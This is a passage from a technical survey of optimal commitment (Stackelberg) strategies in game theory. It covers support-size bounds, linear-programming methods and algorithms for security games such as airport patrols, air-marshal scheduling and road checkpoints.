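The penalty of 2n − 1 in the deterrence game rises with the number of temptations, and some increase is unavoidable. If a successful theft gains the employee 1 and getting caught costs him P, the auditor must check each account with probability at least 1/(1 + P) to deter theft. These n probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so P must be at least n − 1. For example, a penalty of 9 can protect at most ten accounts. The software vendor's customer has 10 to gain and 90 to lose, which is the same ratio, so a vendor who could inspect only one product at a time could deter cheating on at most ten products.

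*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) scales all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so that errors are comparable across games. The employee's payoffs run from −(2n − 1) to 1, a range of 2n, so scaling turns the auditor's best margin of 1 into 1/(2n), which is 0.05 with ten accounts and 0.005 with a hundred. An employee who misjudges his payoffs even slightly may therefore steal anyway.

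Other payoffs would not prevent the margin from shrinking. Suppose the follower's payoffs all lie between 0 and 1, abstaining gives him a, and an unblocked temptation gives him u, which is more than a. If each of the leader's pure strategies blocks only one temptation, she must block some temptation with probability at most 1/n. That temptation gives him at least u(1 − 1/n) on average. Abstaining therefore gives him at most a − u + u/n more than that temptation does, which is less than 1/n because a < u ≤ 1.

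In practice the leader may also be able to choose the penalty. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The hospital can check one of n targets and also sets the fine for a violation, but a high fine does harm too, for instance by creating a fearful workplace. A dummy target can represent the choice to commit no violation. The hospital never audits a target that, even unaudited, would attract the employee less than his best alternative. Full support is therefore necessary only when every target would tempt the employee if the hospital left it unaudited. Choosing the fine also makes the optimum harder to compute, because the constraints multiply the fine by the audit probabilities and the problem is no longer a linear program. *Audit Games* nevertheless gives a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the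 optimum to any desired accuracy.

### How often games need full support

In games with random payoffs, optimal strategies seldom use every pure strategy. In *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Brandl (2016) considered games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which both players have the same n strategies and swapping their roles swaps their payoffs. For a wide range of probability distributions over such games, the optimal strategy uses all n with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ if n is odd and zero if n is even. This probability is 1/4 for three strategies and 1/1024 for eleven.

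Brandl cites a 2004 result by Jonasson on zero-sum games without this symmetry. It shows that, for a broad class of random payoffs, the support of an optimal strategy contains about half of the available actions on average when there are many of them.

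## The general two-player game: how large the support can get and how to find the optimum

In any two-player game, some optimal commitment uses no more pure strategies than the follower has. This bound follows from the standard algorithm for finding such a commitment, which appears in Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) and von Stengel and Zamir (2010).

### One linear program for each reply

As the leader changes her mixture, her payoff can jump wherever the follower switches to another reply. The algorithm avoids the jumps by fixing the reply first. For each follower strategy t, it considers only the mixtures against which t is a best reply, and finds the one that gives the leader the most when he plays t. This is a linear program:

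maximise Σₛ x(s) a(s, t)

subject to

Σₛ x(s) [b(s, t) − b(s, t′)] ≥ 0 for every t′ in T other than t,

Σₛ x(s) = 1,

x(s) ≥ 0 for every s in S.

The unknowns are the probabilities x(s). The |T| − 1 incentive constraints, one for each alternative t′, together make t a best reply.

The algorithm solves this program for every t and keeps the solution with the highest payoff. This solution is optimal because every optimal commitment has a best reply t and is feasible in the program for that t. There are |T| programs, each with |S| variables, so the computation takes polynomial time.

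Suppose the leader has rows A, B and C, the follower has columns X, Y and Z, and the payoffs are:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **B** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **C** | 0, 2 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 |

In the program for X, the leader maximises 8x(A) + 4x(B). Compared with X, the follower gets 1 more from Y in row A, 2 less in row B and the same in row C. He therefore prefers X to Y, or is indifferent, when x(A) ≤ 2x(B). The other constraints work the same way, and the three programs give:

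| Intended reply | Incentive constraints | Best mixture of A, B, C | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | x(A) ≤ 2x(B), x(A) ≤ 2x(C) | ½, ¼, ¼ | 5 |
| Y | x(A) ≥ 2x(B), x(C) ≥ x(B) | 0, 0, 1 | 4 |
| Z | x(A) ≥ 2x(C), x(B) ≥ x(C) | ½, ¼, ¼ | 2.75 |

The leader commits to playing the three rows with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, the follower plays X, and the leader gets 5. If she leaves out any row, she gets at most 4. The programs for X and Z have the same solution because all three replies tie there, but their payoffs differ because the follower plays a different reply in each.

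The program for t has no solution exactly when some mixture of the follower's other strategies is strictly better for him than t in every row. For example, if he had a fourth column that gave him 1 in every row, no mixture of the leader's could make it a best reply, because X always gives him 2.

The algorithm can also skip a program that cannot change the answer. In the deterrence game, the auditor gets 0 from every theft, so once the program for abstaining yields a value of 1, the algorithm can skip the others.

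### Optimal mixtures at the corners

The reply region of t is the set of leader mixtures against which t is a best reply. The program for t allows exactly these mixtures. In the example, the leader's mixtures form a triangle with the pure strategies A, B and C at its corners. The three reply regions are smaller triangles that meet at the mixture (½, ¼, ¼). The other two corners are B and C for X's region, A and C for Y's, and A and B for Z's.

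Within one reply region, the leader's payoff is linear in her probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. In X's region she gets 4 at B, 0 at C and 5 at the meeting point. Bulinski and colleagues use this property to locate her optimal commitments, at least one of which is a corner of a reply region. Any others are mixtures of such corners.

How many rows a corner uses depends on which boundaries meet there. As Bacchiocchi and colleagues explain, each corner of a reply region lies on |S| − 1 independent boundaries. On some boundaries, another reply ties with t. On the others, one of the rows has probability 0. A corner with k positive probabilities has |S| − k rows at 0, which leaves at least

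(|S| − 1) − (|S| − k) = k − 1

boundaries that must be ties.

So a corner can have k positive probabilities only if at least k − 1 alternative replies tie with t. The follower has |T| − 1 alternatives to t, so k is at most |T|. Since k also cannot exceed |S|, some optimal commitment has support of size at most min(|S|, |T|).

We can also see this by starting from an optimal mixture that uses more rows than the ties allow. The leader can then shift probability among those rows without breaking any tie. Because the mixture is optimal, a small shift in either direction cannot raise her payoff. The shift therefore leaves her payoff unchanged, and she can continue until a row drops out or a new tie appears.

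In the deterrence game with four accounts, for example, the even mixture is optimal and has no ties. Without lowering her payoff, the auditor can move probability to account 1 until each of the other three has probability 1/8. Stealing from any of those three then ties with abstaining, so the new mixture is a corner with four rows and three ties.

The traveller's dilemma also fits the count. The leader mixes three claims, and the follower gets the same payoff from claiming 98 or 97 as from his intended claim of 99. In the hiding game, all n places tie for the follower, which allows a support of size n.

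A large support therefore makes the leader more dependent on how the follower breaks ties. If her only optimal commitment mixes k rows, at least k − 1 other replies tie with the intended one. In the example with rows A, B and C, the leader expects 5 if the follower breaks the tie with X, but only 2.5 if he chooses Y and 2.75 if he chooses Z.

### Many rows and few columns

Against a follower with two strategies, the leader needs at most two rows in her support, even if she has a million to choose from, so extra rows alone do not force a larger support.

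Suppose the follower can play Left, which always gives the leader 0, or Right. She has five rows:

| Row | Leader's payoff if he plays Right | Follower's payoff from Right minus his payoff from Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −3 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |

The follower plays Right if the last column averages at least 0. An even mixture of rows 1 and 4 makes that average exactly 0 and gives the leader 8.

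No mixture does better, however many rows it uses. Adding two thirds of the last column to the leader's payoff in each row gives totals of 8, 7⅓, 7⅔, 8 and 5⅓, so the average total for any mixture is at most 8. If the last column averages at least 0, the leader's own payoff cannot average more than 8 either.

The two thirds is the payoff the leader would gain if the follower needed one unit less persuasion. When persuasion is valued at this rate, rows 1 and 4 are equally good for her and the other three are worse. A sixth row might replace one of these two, but she would still need no more than two rows. She could need three only if the follower had a third strategy.

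The leader's optimal commitment can have a large support when the follower has many columns, but it need not. If the follower's best response to one row gives the leader her highest possible payoff, she plays only that row, however many columns he has.

### Gan and An's bounds

Gan and An (2013), in *Minimum Support Size of the Defender's Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies*, derived higher limits with a different argument. They describe each of the leader's pure strategies by a list of 2|T| numbers, which are both players' payoffs against each follower strategy. A mixed strategy's expected payoffs are a weighted average of these lists.

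Carathéodory's theorem implies that any weighted average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. Each of the leader's pure strategies corresponds to a point in 2|T| dimensions, whose coordinates are both players' payoffs against each of the follower's |T| replies. The leader can therefore replace any mixture with one that uses at most 2|T| + 1 pure strategies and gives both players the same expected payoffs against every reply.

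Gan and An then lowered the limit to |T| + 2 by preserving only |T| + 1 numbers: the follower's |T| payoffs and the leader's payoff from the intended reply. The leader's payoffs from the other replies may change. However, if any of those replies tie with the intended one for the follower, they can't become better for the leader than the intended one, because she would then get more than her optimal payoff.

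For the five-row game, these limits are 5 and 4, but the linear program shows that 2 rows are enough. A plot explains the difference. Each row is a point, with the follower's gain from playing Right on the horizontal axis and the leader's payoff on the vertical axis, and the mixtures of rows fill a polygon.

The follower's choice depends only on the difference between his two payoffs, so one horizontal coordinate is enough. In general there are |T| − 1 differences instead of |T| payoffs, which lowers the limit from |T| + 2 to |T| + 1. The optimal mixture must also lie on the edge of the polygon, because from any point inside it the leader could raise her payoff without changing the follower's gain. A point on an edge is a mixture of that edge's two ends, so it never needs a third row. In higher dimensions, a point on the surface likewise needs one fewer strategy, which lowers the limit to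 |T|.

Gan and An's larger limit is still useful because a mixture that reproduces all 2|T| payoffs works as well as the original against a follower who makes mistakes, provided that his behaviour depends only on his expected payoffs. A leader who has deliberately chosen a mixture away from the ties can simplify it in this way without losing her margin, whereas moving to a corner might bring the ties back.

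### More than one optimum

These limits apply to the smallest optimal support, and other optimal commitments may have larger supports. Gan and An's proof shows that the minimum support size is at most |T| + 2, although they write that it "is" |T| + 2.

We can add a sixth row to the five-row game. This row gives the leader 8 if the follower plays Right, and it leaves him indifferent between his two columns. The leader can then get 8 by playing row 6 alone or by mixing rows 1 and 4 evenly. Mixing these two commitments is also optimal, and it gives her a support of three rows against a follower with two strategies.

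Which optimum a solver returns depends on its method. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, so it would return a strategy that uses one or two rows. Interior-point methods move through the interior of the region and tend to end at a mixture of all the optimal corners, which here uses three rows. Most software can then convert that result into a corner. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest support.

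Cases like this depend on exact coincidences between payoffs. For almost all payoff tables, the only optimal commitment is a corner, and its support has at most min(|S|, |T|) strategies.

### Why a large support does not make the problem hard

A leader with 50 rows has 2⁵⁰ − 1 possible supports, more than a thousand trillion, which is too many to test one by one. The linear programs instead treat all 50 probabilities as unknowns at the same time, and the rows with positive probability in the solution form the support. Each program has the same number of variables and constraints whether its solution uses one row or all 50.

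Listing the corners would also be impractical. Bacchiocchi and colleagues' upper limit on the number of corners of a reply region is about 10²⁹ for a game with 50 rows and 50 columns. Linear programming algorithms find the best corner without visiting them all.

Trying out a grid of probabilities is much worse than solving the programs. If every probability has to be a multiple of 1/N, Conitzer counts

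(N + |S| − 1)! / (N! (|S| − 1)!)

mixtures. For 50 rows and probabilities in whole tenths, this is about 63 billion. Even so, none of them uses more than ten rows, since each row in the support needs at least one tenth. With whole percentages, the number of mixtures exceeds 10³⁹.

A grid can also miss the ties that an optimal commitment depends on. In the traveller's dilemma, suppose the leader rounds her three probabilities of one third. If she claims 100, 99 and 97 with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the follower still claims 99 and she gets 98.32, almost the optimum. If she uses 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34 instead, he claims 97 and she gets 95.68.

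Linear programming gives the probabilities as exact fractions. At a corner, they solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients come from the payoffs, so their numerators and denominators stay manageably short. This holds even in the games Hansen and colleagues built, where one necessary probability shrinks faster than exponentially as rows are added. The number of digits needed to write that probability grows only slightly faster than the number of rows.

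Finding a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game appears to be much harder. Each player's mixture must be a best reply to the other's, so each must make the other player indifferent among the strategies in that player's support. If both supports were known, a linear program would find the probabilities, but the number of possible pairs of supports grows exponentially with the number of strategies. In the leader's problem, only the follower has to play a best reply, and he can always do so with a pure strategy, so there are only |T| cases to consider.

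Conitzer reports that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium. The best-known method, which Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964, takes exponential time on some families of games. Even with two players, the problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. Every problem in this class has a solution, but the path that leads to it may be exponentially long. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would give one for every problem in the class.

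It is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium in which a particular row has positive probability. Deciding the same for optimal commitments takes only a few more linear programs, one for each reply that achieves the leader's optimal payoff. Each program fixes her payoff at that level and maximises the row's probability.

The contrast assumes that these classes of problems are hard. If P equalled NP, equilibria would also be easy to find. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) lists P versus NP among the problems that AI had not solved by November 2026.

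### From linear programs to games

Conitzer and Sandholm showed that one can also translate in the other direction, from a linear program to a game. Take this program:

maximise 2x₁ + x₂

subject to 5x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

Replacing x₂ by 1 − x₁ turns the first constraint into x₁ ≤ 1/3 and the objective into 1 + x₁. The solution is x₁ = 1/3 and x₂ = 2/3, with a value of 4/3.

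To build the game, give the leader one row for each variable, and give the follower a column called Accept and a column called Object. If he accepts, the leader gets the variable's coefficient in the objective, and he gets 0. If he objects, she gets 0, and he gets the variable's coefficient in the constraint minus the limit of 3:

| | Accept | Object |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |

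Since the probabilities add up to 1, the follower's expected payoff from objecting is 2x₁ − x₂ = 5x₁ + 2x₂ − 3. This is the amount by which the leader's mixture exceeds the limit. He accepts if it is zero or negative, so she maximises 2x₁ + x₂ subject to this constraint. Her optimal commitment is to play row 1 with probability 1/3 and row 2 with probability 2/3.

A program with more constraints needs one Object column per constraint. The leader's payoff in these columns must be lower than any payoff she could get if the follower accepts. If she cannot avoid an objection, the original program has no solution.

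The variables of a linear program do not usually add up to 1, but if their total cannot exceed some bound, one can divide each variable by that bound and give the remaining probability to an extra row.

The construction also shows that the limit of min(|S|, |T|) cannot be lowered, whatever the probabilities involved. Any mixture of three rows can serve as an example. The mixture with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is the only one that maximises x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₂ ≤ 0.3 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. The corresponding game has three rows and three columns, and this mixture is the leader's only optimal commitment.

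Because of this translation, any method that found optimal commitments much faster than linear programming would speed up linear programming too. This holds even for zero-sum games. According to Conitzer, Dantzig showed in 1951 that solving zero-sum games is equivalent to linear programming, except for one case that Ilan Adler settled in 2013.

Improvements in linear programming also carry over to the leader's problem. In Khachiyan's 1979 algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends partly on how many digits the payoffs have. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Whether linear programming has such an algorithm was the ninth problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list, and Natura (February 2026) still treated it as open in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*.

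Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* reports that OpenAI solved the problem in November 2026. The number of operations needed to find an optimal commitment is therefore bounded by a polynomial in |S| and |T| alone. This does not necessarily make ordinary games faster to solve, since existing software already handles them well.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the same batch of results included a disproof of that conjecture. The conjecture held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along edges, so on some linear programs no version of it can finish in a polynomial number of steps. This also happens in some games, because any polytope, once shrunk to fit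 among the leader's mixtures, is the reply region of some follower strategy. To guarantee polynomial time, the leader has to use a method other than simplex.

### A single linear program

The |T| programs can also become one, as Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, showed. Its variables are p(s, t), the probability that the leader plays s and recommends t to the follower:

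maximise Σₛ Σₜ p(s, t) a(s, t)

subject to

Σₛ p(s, t) [b(s, t) − b(s, t′)] ≥ 0 for every t and t′ in T,

Σₛ Σₜ p(s, t) = 1,

p(s, t) ≥ 0 for every s in S and t in T.

The incentive constraints make the follower willing to obey each recommendation. Each one involves the variables for only one recommended t, so the variables fall into |T| blocks. Setting every block except one to zero gives the earlier program for that block's t.

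With one follower, the leader gains nothing by varying her recommendation. In Conitzer and Sandholm's two-by-two game, suppose that she plays Top and recommends Left 40% of the time, and mixes the rows evenly and recommends Right the other 60%. She averages 2 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, for an overall payoff of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.9. She would get 3.5 if she always mixed the rows evenly and recommended Right.

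Conitzer and Korzhyk prove the general case with the same shift. They scale down one block's probabilities and scale up those of another block whose average payoff for the leader is at least as high. Multiplying a whole block by a positive number preserves its incentive constraints, because each depends only on the sign of a total over the block. The shift never lowers the leader's payoff, and repeating it leaves a single block, which is an ordinary mixed commitment with one intended reply.

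If a solver returns an optimal solution with several blocks, those blocks must all have the same average payoff. The leader can choose any one of them, scale its probabilities to add up to 1, and commit to the result. The simplex method never returns such a solution, because every corner of the merged program lies within one block.

For a game with 50 rows and 50 columns, the merged program has 2,500 variables and 2,450 incentive constraints, while each of the 50 separate programs has 50 variables and 49 incentive constraints. Conitzer and Korzhyk compared the two approaches on games of this size from GAMUT, a collection of programs that generate test games. They drew 50 games from each class and solved them with CPLEX, a commercial solver.

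The single program was usually much faster and was slower only on random zero-sum games. Conitzer and Korzhyk suggest that this is because a solver given the whole problem can rule out poor replies early, whereas the separate approach fully solves a program for every reply. A leader who solves the programs separately can get some of the same speedup by skipping any reply for which the leader's highest payoff in the table is below the best result so far.

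In preliminary tests on larger random games, the single program lost its advantage, and the separate programs seemed to scale slightly better. Conitzer and Korzhyk suspect that the single program needs too much memory. Each separate program needs only one reply's constraints in memory, and different computers can solve the programs in parallel.

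## Security patrols: a few schedules out of trillions

The linear programs for a table game need a variable for each of the leader's pure strategies. A police force that can send 10 guards to any of 100 places has about 17 trillion pure strategies, so its programs are too large to write out in full. The force never needs to mix more than about a hundred of these strategies, but it is difficult to find the right ones.

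### Guards, targets and coverage

In the basic security game, the leader is a defender with m identical guards and n targets to protect, where m is smaller than n. Her pure strategies, called allocations, are the ways to choose m different targets and put one guard at each. The follower is an attacker who picks one target. Both players' payoffs depend only on which target he picks and whether it is guarded.

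The coverage probability c(t) is the probability that target t has a guard. If he attacks t, the defender expects

c(t) × (her payoff if t is guarded) + (1 − c(t)) × (her payoff if t is unguarded),

and his expected payoff has the same form. Two mixtures with the same coverage probabilities therefore have the same effect on both players, whatever allocations they contain. He strikes only once, so he does not care whether the guards at two targets tend to be on duty on the same days.

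Gan and An illustrate this with three targets and a varying number of guards. In their notation, (1, 1, 0) means that the first two targets have guards and the third does not. A defender who plays (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) with probability ¼ each covers every target half the time. She gets the same coverage by playing only (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with probability ½ each. (Their paper prints the third allocation as (0, 1, 0), which must be a slip, because the coverage would then be 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25.)

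Such a reduction is always possible by Carathéodory's theorem. The coverage of a mixture is a list of n numbers, so n + 1 allocations are enough to reproduce it, or 101 for 100 targets. This bound applies to any mixture. The general limit of min(|S|, |T|) is one lower, but it guarantees only that some optimal commitment has a support that small.

Several American agencies have used such mixtures to set their schedules. Software at Los Angeles International Airport randomly chose where to put road checkpoints and dog patrols. The Federal Air Marshals Service used a similar system to assign marshals to flights, and the Coast Guard used one for its patrols in the port of Boston. *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) reports that the airport's problem was small enough for a computer to list every allocation,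 but the air marshals' was not.

### From coverage to actual postings

Since only coverage matters, the defender can choose the coverage probabilities first and then look for allocations that produce them. She still solves one linear program for each target, but the only variables are the n coverage probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most m. For 100 targets, she solves 100 programs with 100 variables each.

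A defender has two guards for four sites, A, B, C and D, worth 12, 6, 4 and 3. The attacker gains a site's value if it is unguarded and nothing otherwise, and the defender loses what he gains. If she always guards A and B, he attacks C and she loses 4. Her best coverage probabilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which make her expected loss 2.4 whichever site he attacks.

To turn these numbers into postings, she can lay them end to end along a line of length 2. A then takes up the stretch from 0 to 0.8, B from 0.8 to 1.4, C from 1.4 to 1.8, and D the rest. She draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and posts guards at the sites that contain the points u and u + 1. No stretch is longer than 1, so the two guards never end up at the same site. The result is a mixture of three of the six possible pairs:

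| Random number u | Guards at | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | A and B | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | A and C | 0.4 |
| 0.8 to 1 | B and D | 0.2 |

With n targets, this method never uses more than n allocations.

If the guards are not interchangeable, the defender needs a probability for each pair of guard and target. Suppose a dog team should be at targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an officer who cannot work at target 1 should be at targets 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Drawing the two posts independently would send both to the same target 24% of the time. She can avoid this by drawing them together:

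| Dog team | Officer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | Target 3 | 0.3 |
| Target 1 | Target 2 | 0.2 |
| Target 2 | Target 3 | 0.3 |
| Target 3 | Target 2 | 0.2 |

The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists whenever each guard's probabilities and each target's probabilities add up to at most 1. Korzhyk and colleagues use it to solve this version in polynomial time. The number of allocations in the mixture grows no faster than the square of m + n.

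### When one guard covers several targets

An air marshal who flies out on one flight and back on another protects both. A set of targets that one guard can cover in a single assignment is called a schedule. Coverage probabilities that look feasible may be impossible to achieve with the available schedules.

In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, two guards protect four targets, A, B, C and D. One guard can cover either A and B or C and D, and the other can cover either A and D or B and C. If each guard uses each of his schedules half the time, he covers each target with probability ½. A linear program that adds the two guards' probabilities gives every target a coverage probability of 1. But the two chosen schedules always overlap in one target, which leaves another unguarded, so if the defender covers all four equally, each is covered with probability at most ¾.

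A cleverer program might avoid such errors, but in general no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. Korzhyk and colleagues worked out which cases are tractable:

| Guards | One target per schedule | Up to two, one from each of two groups | Up to two, any pairs | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Different | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

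The second column of results applies to air marshals who take one outbound and one return flight. All the hardness results hold even for zero-sum games.

The proof for schedules of three targets uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some sets in a collection of three-element sets cover every element exactly once. Each element becomes a target, each set becomes a schedule, and the defender has one guard for every three targets. She gets 1 if the attacked target has a guard and 0 otherwise. She can guarantee 1 only if her guards can cover every target at once, which requires an exact cover.

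When it does exist, the optimal commitment is a single pure strategy, so the problem can be hard even when the support has size one. The bound on support size guarantees that a short list of allocations is good enough, but it doesn't provide a way to find that list.

Korzhyk and colleagues add that in all the games they studied, an optimal commitment is also part of a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, a result they credit to Yin and colleagues (2010). So when an optimal commitment is hard to compute, the defender's equilibrium strategy is equally hard to compute.

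### Column generation

A solver does not need all the allocations in advance. Column generation starts with a few and adds others only when they would help. The name comes from the layout of a linear program, in which each pure strategy supplies one column of numbers. The method repeats four steps:

1. Solve the linear program with only the allocations found so far.
2. Read off from the solution a price for each target, which is how much extra coverage there would be worth to the defender.
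3. Find the allocation with the highest total price among all possible allocations.
4. If it is worth more than the allocations already in use, add it and return to the first step. Otherwise stop, because no allocation can improve the mixture.

In the game with four sites, the method might run like this:

| Round | Pairs available | Defender's loss | Prices at A, B, C, D | Pair added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
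| 1 | AB | 4 | 0, 0, 4, 0 | AC |
| 2 | AB, AC | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | BD |
| 3 | AB, AC, BD | 2.4 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | none |

In the first round, the attacker strikes C, so only a guard at C has value. In the second, he strikes D. In the third, a guard has the same value everywhere, so no pair is better than those already in the mixture. The method has found the optimum without checking the other three pairs individually. In a game that is not zero-sum, the defender has to run the method separately for each target she might want the attacker to strike.

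With identical guards and schedules of up to two targets, the third step is to choose pairs of targets with the greatest total weight. This is a variant of the matching problem and takes polynomial time. Khachiyan's algorithm for linear programs can work with this step alone, without a full list of allocations. Korzhyk and colleagues used it to prove that this case can be solved in polynomial time, although simple column generation has no such guarantee.

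*Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* (Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, 2010) introduces a solver called ASPEN for the NP-hard cases. ASPEN treats the third step as the problem of sending guards through a network, where each route from start to finish passes through the targets of one schedule. It also solves an easier version of the game that ignores most of the scheduling constraints. The solution gives an upper bound on the defender's payoff if a given target is attacked, so ASPEN can skip targets that cannot beat its best result so far.

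One of their examples has five flights and three air marshals. The flights form a ring, and each marshal can cover two neighbouring flights, but no flight may carry more than one marshal. Two marshals can then cover four flights, and the third cannot be assigned. The defender gets 1 if the attacked flight has a marshal and −5 if it does not, and the attacker gets −1 and 5 respectively.

Her optimal commitment mixes all five arrangements evenly, which covers each flight with probability 0.8 and gives her −0.2. If she dropped one arrangement, one flight would always be covered, but the others would be covered at most three quarters of the time, and she would get −0.5. This is the hiding game again, with the uncovered flight as the hiding place. The algorithm that the air marshals used at the time works with coverage probabilities, and its solution wrongly puts a marshal on every flight with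 probability 1.

Jain and colleagues also tested ASPEN on random games with 200 targets, 1,000 schedules and 10 guards. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 schedules out of 1,000. ASPEN generated an average of 510 to 941 combinations, depending on how many targets each schedule covered. The optimal mixture needs at most 200 of these, because the attacker has only 200 pure strategies.

### Why coverage fails on road networks

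The attacker may also have too many pure strategies to list. On a road network, the defender puts checkpoints on streets, and the attacker chooses a path from some entry point to a target. He fails if his path has a checkpoint on it. In a network with 20 junctions, a street between every pair of junctions and five checkpoints, the defender has about 2 billion allocations and the attacker has about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ paths. The limit of min(|S|, |T|) is then about 2 billion, which is too large to be useful.

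Coverage probabilities no longer describe her strategy either. In a counterexample from Gan and An, the attacker can take an upper route, made up of streets 1 and 2, or a lower route, made up of streets 3 and 4. The defender has two checkpoints:

| Even mixture of | Coverage of each street | Chance of catching him |
|---|---|---|
| streets 1 and 3, streets 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| streets 1 and 2, streets 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

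The first mixture always puts one checkpoint on each route, while the second puts two on one route and leaves the other open. The relevant quantity is the probability that a path has at least one checkpoint, and this depends on which streets have checkpoints on the same day.

An earlier algorithm called RANGER ignored this problem and added up the coverage along each path. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) showed that the results can be arbitrarily bad. In its example, three parallel streets lead to a first target, a single street leads from there to a second, and the defender has two checkpoints.

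If the targets are worth 1 and 100, RANGER covers each of the parallel streets with probability 0.502 and the last street with probability 0.493, and predicts an expected loss of about 0.5. But whenever the last street has no checkpoint, both checkpoints are on parallel streets, which leaves one parallel street open. An attacker who picks a parallel street at random and continues to the second target succeeds 17% of the time, so the defender's expected loss is about 17. If she always blocked the last street and put the other checkpoint on a random parallel street, it would be only ⅔.

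RANGER's errors were also large on real maps. On networks of 45 and 129 junctions from southern Mumbai, with targets worth 500 on average, the defender lost an average of 215 and 250 more, respectively, with RANGER's strategies than with the optimal ones.

Coverage also doesn't determine the payoffs when the number of guards at a target matters. In another of Gan and An's examples, the attacker gets −15 if he always meets one guard, but 5 on average if he is equally likely to meet none or two, even though the average number of guards is the same. In that game he still has only n targets to choose from, so a small mixture is enough.

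### The double-oracle method

When neither player's strategies fit in a table, a solver can generate both lists as it goes. In this setting, an oracle is a procedure that finds a player's best reply among all his or her strategies. For a zero-sum game, the double-oracle method works like this:

1. Start with a few pure strategies for each player.
2. Solve the small game in which the players have only these strategies.
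3. Find each player's best reply, in the full game, to the other's mixture from the small game.
4. If either reply does better than the small game's solution, add the new replies and return to the second step. Otherwise stop.

When the method stops, neither player can gain by switching to any other strategy in the full game, so the two mixtures are an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the defender's mixture is then also her optimal commitment. The method always stops, because there are only finitely many strategies to add. The defender can also use the best replies to bound how far the current solution is from the optimum, and stop early once that bound is small enough.

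Jain and colleagues proved that finding the best reply on road networks is NP-hard for both players. They computed the replies with integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. On a Mumbai network with 252 junctions, at least 10¹² paths and about 10¹⁰ allocations of four checkpoints, their solver found the optimum in about nine and a half hours. With one checkpoint, it took 17 seconds.

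On a test network with 50 junctions and two checkpoints, the algorithm needed about 310 rounds to find the optimal mixture, and about 210 to get within 1% of the highest target value. Each round adds at most one allocation, so that mixture contains at most slightly more than 310 allocations, although the general limit is far higher.

### When the method is slow

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the number of rounds double oracle needs can grow exponentially. One reason is that the optimal mixture can have a large support. In their first example, one player chooses k binary digits and the other tries to guess them, which is the hiding game with 2ᵏ places. The only optimal mixture uses every place, and each round adds at most one, so double oracle needs exponentially many rounds to find it. However, it gets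 within ε of the optimum after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε.

Their second example is slow even though each player needs only one pure strategy. Two players each name a number from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, or 2 if the numbers differ by exactly one. If the numbers are equal, neither player wins anything. In the only equilibrium, both players name 2ᵏ − 1.

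If both players start with 0, the best reply is 1, because it wins 2 and any other number wins at most 1. In the next round, both play 1 and the best reply is 2. The method climbs one number at a time, so with numbers of 40 binary digits it takes about a trillion rounds. Choosing the starting numbers at random reduces this only by a constant factor. Stopping early does not help, because until the end a player could gain 2 by naming the next number.

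Such games seem to be rare in practice. Zhang and Sandholm report that the method usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games far too large to list. Other methods have better guarantees in some cases. *Solving Zero-Sum Games Using Best-Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* gives efficient algorithms for zero-sum games in which one player has only n pure strategies and an oracle can quickly find the other player's best reply.

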